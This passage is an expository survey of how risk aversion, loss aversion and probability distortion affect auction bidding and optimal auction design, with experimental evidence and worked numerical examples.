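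Some evidence conflicts with risk aversion more sharply. People also bid above their values in second-price auctions, where concave utility does not affect bids. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions*, note that second-price and ascending auctions should lead to the same results but systematically fail to do so in experiments. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Varying the number of bidders in the first-price sealed-bid auction*, gave participants no feedback between auctions. Average bids were above the risk-neutral level with few bidders but below it with many. No concave utility function predicts bids below that level when values are private and certain.

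Cox and colleagues suggest that bidders may enjoy winning itself, which would raise bids in both formats. To test a model with this feature, they had people bid against computerised rivals and added a fixed bonus or fee for winning. Bids shifted as the model predicted in 35 of 45 cases. This shows that people respond to an extra reward for winning, without showing that they enjoy winning itself.

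Measuring risk attitudes outside the auction has not settled the dispute, because people who choose safer lotteries do not reliably bid more.

### The calibration objection

Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that expected utility cannot plausibly explain risk aversion over small sums. Square-root utility over winnings values a 50% chance of $10 at only $2.50. A participant with constant absolute risk aversion over her wealth would need a coefficient of about 0.244 per dollar to value the chance that low. She would then refuse any coin toss that might lose her $3, however large the possible prize, because e^(0.244·3) is more than 2, and people do not generally behave this way. A person with logarithmic utility and $10,000 of wealth would value the same 50% chance at a fraction of a cent less than $5.

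Cox and colleagues avoid the problem by defining utility over income from the auction rather than total wealth. This is consistent with expected utility, whose axioms do not specify what the prizes are. But the bidder then judges each auction as if she had no other money, and a theory that allows this loses much of what made expected utility attractive. The alternative is to drop expected utility and look for preferences under which small risks matter.

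### Bidding for uncertain objects

Precautionary bidding gives a separate test, because the theory predicts that risk in the object lowers first-price bids by more than the bidder's own risk premium. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Precautionary Bidding*, tested this with 75 students in Munich. The students first stated the lowest price at which they would sell each of eleven lotteries. One lottery paid €6.36 or €2.36 with equal chance, and they valued it at €3.94 on average.

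The students then took part in twelve first-price auctions in groups of three. Each student bid for two of the lotteries and, in other auctions, for guaranteed sums equal to the prices she had stated for those lotteries. She did not know where these sums came from. If only her risk premium mattered, she should bid the same for a lottery as for the matching sum.

The students did significantly better in the auctions for lotteries, as the theory predicts for decreasing absolute risk aversion. The comparison uses each student's own valuation, so it does not depend on any particular utility function. When Kocher and colleagues fitted an expected-utility equilibrium, it predicted bids for sure amounts reasonably well but not bids for lotteries. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect more than it supports the model that first explained it.

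### Bidders with unequal risk aversion

Most design results assume that all bidders share one utility function, which the experiments contradict. Equilibrium with unequal risk aversion is hard to solve by hand. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, compute it numerically for two bidders with values uniform on [0, 100]. One is risk neutral and the other has utility x^0.8. Their average profits are:

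| Auction | Both risk neutral | Risk-averse bidder | Her risk-neutral rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 16.6 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| All-pay | 16.6 | 16.5 | 14.6 |

The risk-averse bidder earns more money than her rival, even though she is not trying to maximise her profit. She bids higher and wins more often, while her rival still shades his bids. Each earns less than if both were risk neutral, and the seller earns more.

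Suppose instead that each bidder wrongly believes the other has the same attitude to risk. A bidder with square-root utility then bids two thirds of her value, and a risk-neutral rival bids half of his. On the same scale, she earns 13.5 and he earns 12.5. Learning her true attitude would not help him, because half his value is still his best bid against her.

Bichler and colleagues also consider two firms that bid repeatedly through software and can choose the software's attitude to risk. In equilibrium, both firms choose risk-seeking software for first-price auctions and risk-averse software for all-pay auctions. In both cases, the software bids less than two risk-neutral bidders would.

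### Why bids alone do not reveal risk aversion

In field auctions, researchers see bids but not values. Suppose two bidders face each other in many first-price auctions, and their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3. A bidder's first-order condition is u(v − b)/u′(v − b) = G(b)/g(b), where G is the distribution of her rival's bids and g is its density. For these bids, the right side equals b.

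If the bidders are risk neutral, the left side is v − b, so v = 2b and values are uniform between 0 and 4/3. With square-root utility, the left side is 2(v − b), so v = 1.5b and values are uniform between 0 and 1. Both explanations fit the bids perfectly, but they have different implications for the seller. An ascending auction would also earn 0.444 on average if bidders are risk neutral, but only 0.333 if they have square-root utility.

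Bids from auctions with different numbers of bidders can distinguish risk neutrality from risk aversion. With three bidders and each model's distribution of values unchanged, the highest possible bid would be 0.889 for risk-neutral bidders and 0.800 for bidders with square-root utility. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009) used the restriction that the distribution of values does not depend on the number of bidders to identify the utility function without assuming its shape. This restriction fails if better objects attract more bidders and the researcher cannot observe their quality.

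Researchers can also estimate bidders' risk aversion from auctions of similar objects in two formats, because bids in an ascending auction reveal values whatever the bidders' risk attitudes. Lu and Perrigne did this in 2008 with timber sales, some by ascending auction and others by sealed bid. Pease and Whitmeyer write that field studies commonly estimate substantial curvature in bidders' utility, and that decisions to enter an auction can also provide the variation needed for these estimates.

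Procurement auctions provide further evidence. In the bridge-maintenance auctions that Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) studied, contractors bid a unit price for each material, and the final quantities are uncertain. A contractor can reduce her risk by bidding less on the items whose quantities are hardest to predict and more on the others. How she spreads her total bid across the items therefore provides information about risk aversion that the total alone does not.

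Square-root utility and pessimism about probabilities lead to the same first-price bids whatever the number of rivals, so adding bidders would not help to tell them apart. Yet the seller should use quite different auctions in the two cases.

### First-order risk aversion and full insurance

Gershkov and colleagues study preferences with constant risk aversion, meaning that a person's choice between two gambles doesn't change when every outcome is increased by the same sum or multiplied by the same positive number. Under expected utility, only risk-neutral preferences satisfy both conditions. Many other preferences also satisfy them, including those in Menahem Yaari's dual theory, where utility is linear in money but people distort probabilities.

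Let g(p) be the sure amount that a bidder finds as good as a chance p of gaining 1. The pessimistic bidder above has g(p) = p². A coin toss for ±0.1 is worth −0.05 to her, and a coin toss for ±0.01 is worth −0.005. Her cost of risk shrinks in proportion to the stake, which economists call first-order risk aversion. To a bidder with u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the same tosses are worth about −0.005 and −0.00005. Her risk aversion is second-order, because the cost shrinks with the square of the stake.

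This difference reverses the trade-off in Maskin and Riley's best auction, which uses risk to deter higher types. Under second-order risk aversion, removing the last bit of risk from an almost fully insured bidder brings in almost no extra premium but still weakens the deterrent. Under first-order risk aversion, the extra premium does not shrink in this way.

The proof that full insurance is best shows how the seller can improve any truthful auction. Let V(z) be the sure amount that type z finds as good as her lottery in that auction. The seller insures her as in Dughmi and Peres's mechanism, but leaves her V(z) instead of her average gain. An honest bidder is as well off as before, and the seller keeps the difference between the bidder's average gain and V(z).

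A type v who reports z used to hold type z's lottery plus an extra v − z if she won. With constant risk aversion, two gambles held together are worth at least the sum of their separate values, because one may offset the other. She now holds V(z) for certain plus the same extra gamble, and together these are worth exactly the sum of their separate values, so lying is no more attractive than before.

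Under full insurance, a bidder's rent must grow at a rate between g(Q) and 1 − g(1 − Q), and the seller chooses the lower rate. With g(p) = p² and a 50% chance of winning (Q = 0.5), the lower rate is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a risk-neutral bidder.

Suppose two such bidders have values uniform on [0, 1] and the higher value wins. Under full insurance, type v's rent is v³/3. A bidder with value 0.6 pays 0.528 if she wins and receives 0.072 if she loses. The seller earns 0.500, compared with 0.444 from a first-price auction and 0.333 from a second-price auction. With square-root utility, the first-price and second-price revenues are unchanged, but the seller earns only 0.333 from full insurance.

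The seller can raise revenue slightly, to 0.503, by sometimes withholding the object from bidders with values below ½. Lotteries raise revenue more when there is only one buyer. Gershkov and colleagues show that a buyer with value v should get the object with probability v/(2(1 − v)) up to v = 2/3 and for certain above that. A buyer with value 0.5 gets it half the time, paying 0.472 when she gets it and receiving 0.028 when she does not. Revenue is 0.275, 10% more than from the best posted price.

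In general, the seller's revenue rises as these bidders become more risk averse, and she excludes fewer types than she would with risk-neutral bidders. Nevertheless, Chawla and colleagues prove that when a buyer distorts probabilities in this way, a posted price earns a fixed share of the maximum revenue in their model, unless the buyer gives almost no weight to gains that are not nearly certain.

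Sellers rarely pay losing bidders. Premium auctions, which date back to the Middle Ages, come close by rewarding one or more high losing bidders. Gershkov and colleagues suggest that legal or budget limits usually prevent sellers from compensating losers.

### Loss aversion and the all-pay auction

Loss-averse bidders dislike falling short of their expectations more than they like exceeding them. The best auction to run with them depends on whether they compare the object and the money with their expectations together or separately.

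If they do, they can fall into Gershkov and colleagues' class. When losses count twice as much as gains in the comparison, g(p) = p², so the full-insurance example above also describes a loss-averse bidder.

Eisenhuth (2010), in *Auction Design with Loss Averse Bidders*, assumes instead that bidders feel gains and losses separately for the object and for money. He proves that an all-pay auction with a minimum bid is then optimal. In that auction, a bidder pays the same whether she wins or loses, so she never pays more than she expected. If losers pay only a share of their bids, revenue rises with that share.

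Suppose a bidder wins with probability 0.6 and pays 1 only if she wins, so that she pays 0.6 on average. For the bidder who adds everything up, the price lowers utility by 0.36, less than the average payment, because it reduces a gain she was not counting on. For the bidder who keeps separate accounts, it lowers utility by 0.84, more than the average payment, because she also dislikes the uncertainty.

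With two bidders, uniform values and losses that count twice as much as gains, the seller earns:

| How bidders count losses | First-price | All-pay | Winners pay their value more than losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and money together | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Object and money separately | 0.282 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The last column gives the rule that fully insures bidders in the first row. For bidders in the second row, the same rule makes payments vary widely, which they strongly dislike.

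The laboratory evidence on separate accounts is mixed. In all-pay experiments, people with low values bid less than risk-neutral theory predicts and people with high values bid more. Separate accounts imply this pattern, since the all-pay bid in the example is 2v³/3 instead of v²/2. But they also imply that first-price bidders with values below 0.86 bid less than half their value, whereas experiments usually find overbidding. One possible reason is that experimenters pay participants their values in cash, so there is no separate object to keep an account for. If so, experiments with cash values are weak evidence of how people bid for a house or a painting.

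### Truthful reporting without the independence axiom

If a bidder's value is certain, the argument for bidding that value in a second-price auction does not depend on the independence axiom, because it compares amounts of money case by case.

The argument fails if the object is itself a lottery. Suppose the object is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to a bidder with g(p) = p². At a known price, she would buy it for anything up to 0.25. In a second-price auction against a rival whose bid is uniform on [0, 1], bidding b is worth −b²/4 − b³/12 to her, so she does best to bid zero. She combines the chance of winning with the chance that the object pays off, and gives the resulting small probability very little weight. An expected-utility bidder would evaluate the purchase separately at each possible price and bid the price at which she is indifferent between buying and not buying.

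Karni and Safra raised this question about auctions in 1989. It also matters for experiments, because Kocher and colleagues asked for selling prices using a similar procedure, in which the price is random and people who maximize expected utility do best by answering honestly. Kocher and colleagues' result held up in a control experiment that addressed such problems.

The proof of the revelation principle does not need the independence axiom if each bidder chooses only once. In an auction with several rounds, a bidder whose preferences violate the axiom may change her mind between rounds, and the proof may then fail.

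For example, a bidder with g(p) = p² wins 1 with probability ½ and otherwise chooses between a certain 0.3 and a coin toss for 1. Before the first draw, planning to take the coin toss is worth 0.75² ≈ 0.563 to her, and planning to take the 0.3 is worth 0.3 + 0.7·0.5² = 0.475. Once she learns that she did not win the first draw, the coin toss is worth only 0.5² = 0.25, so she takes the 0.3. The independence axiom rules out such reversals.

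A seller could exploit these bidders with a dynamic auction that no direct mechanism can copy. Gershkov and colleagues therefore assume either that the seller uses only one-shot mechanisms or that bidders foresee the problem and can commit to a plan. If g is not convex, the best auction may also treat identical bidders differently, whereas under expected utility a coin toss to decide which bidder gets which treatment solves this problem.

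### When value depends on wealth

All of these models treat the object as worth a fixed sum v to the bidder. Baisa drops that assumption but keeps expected utility. Suppose a bidder's utility is the square root of her money, plus 0.5 if she owns the object. She would pay up to 1.164 for it if she had 2 units of money, and up to 1.482 if she had 3.

This bidder would pay 0.645 in advance for a half chance of the object, which is more than half of the 1.164 she would pay to get it for certain. This is because each further unit of money she gives up hurts her more. A seller facing two such bidders earns 1.164 by selling the object to one of them, but 1.289 by selling each a half chance.

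Baisa proposes a probability demand mechanism, which uses this willingness to buy a chance of winning. According to Gershkov and colleagues, it outperforms all standard auctions when bidders have such preferences, though Baisa does not identify the best mechanism.
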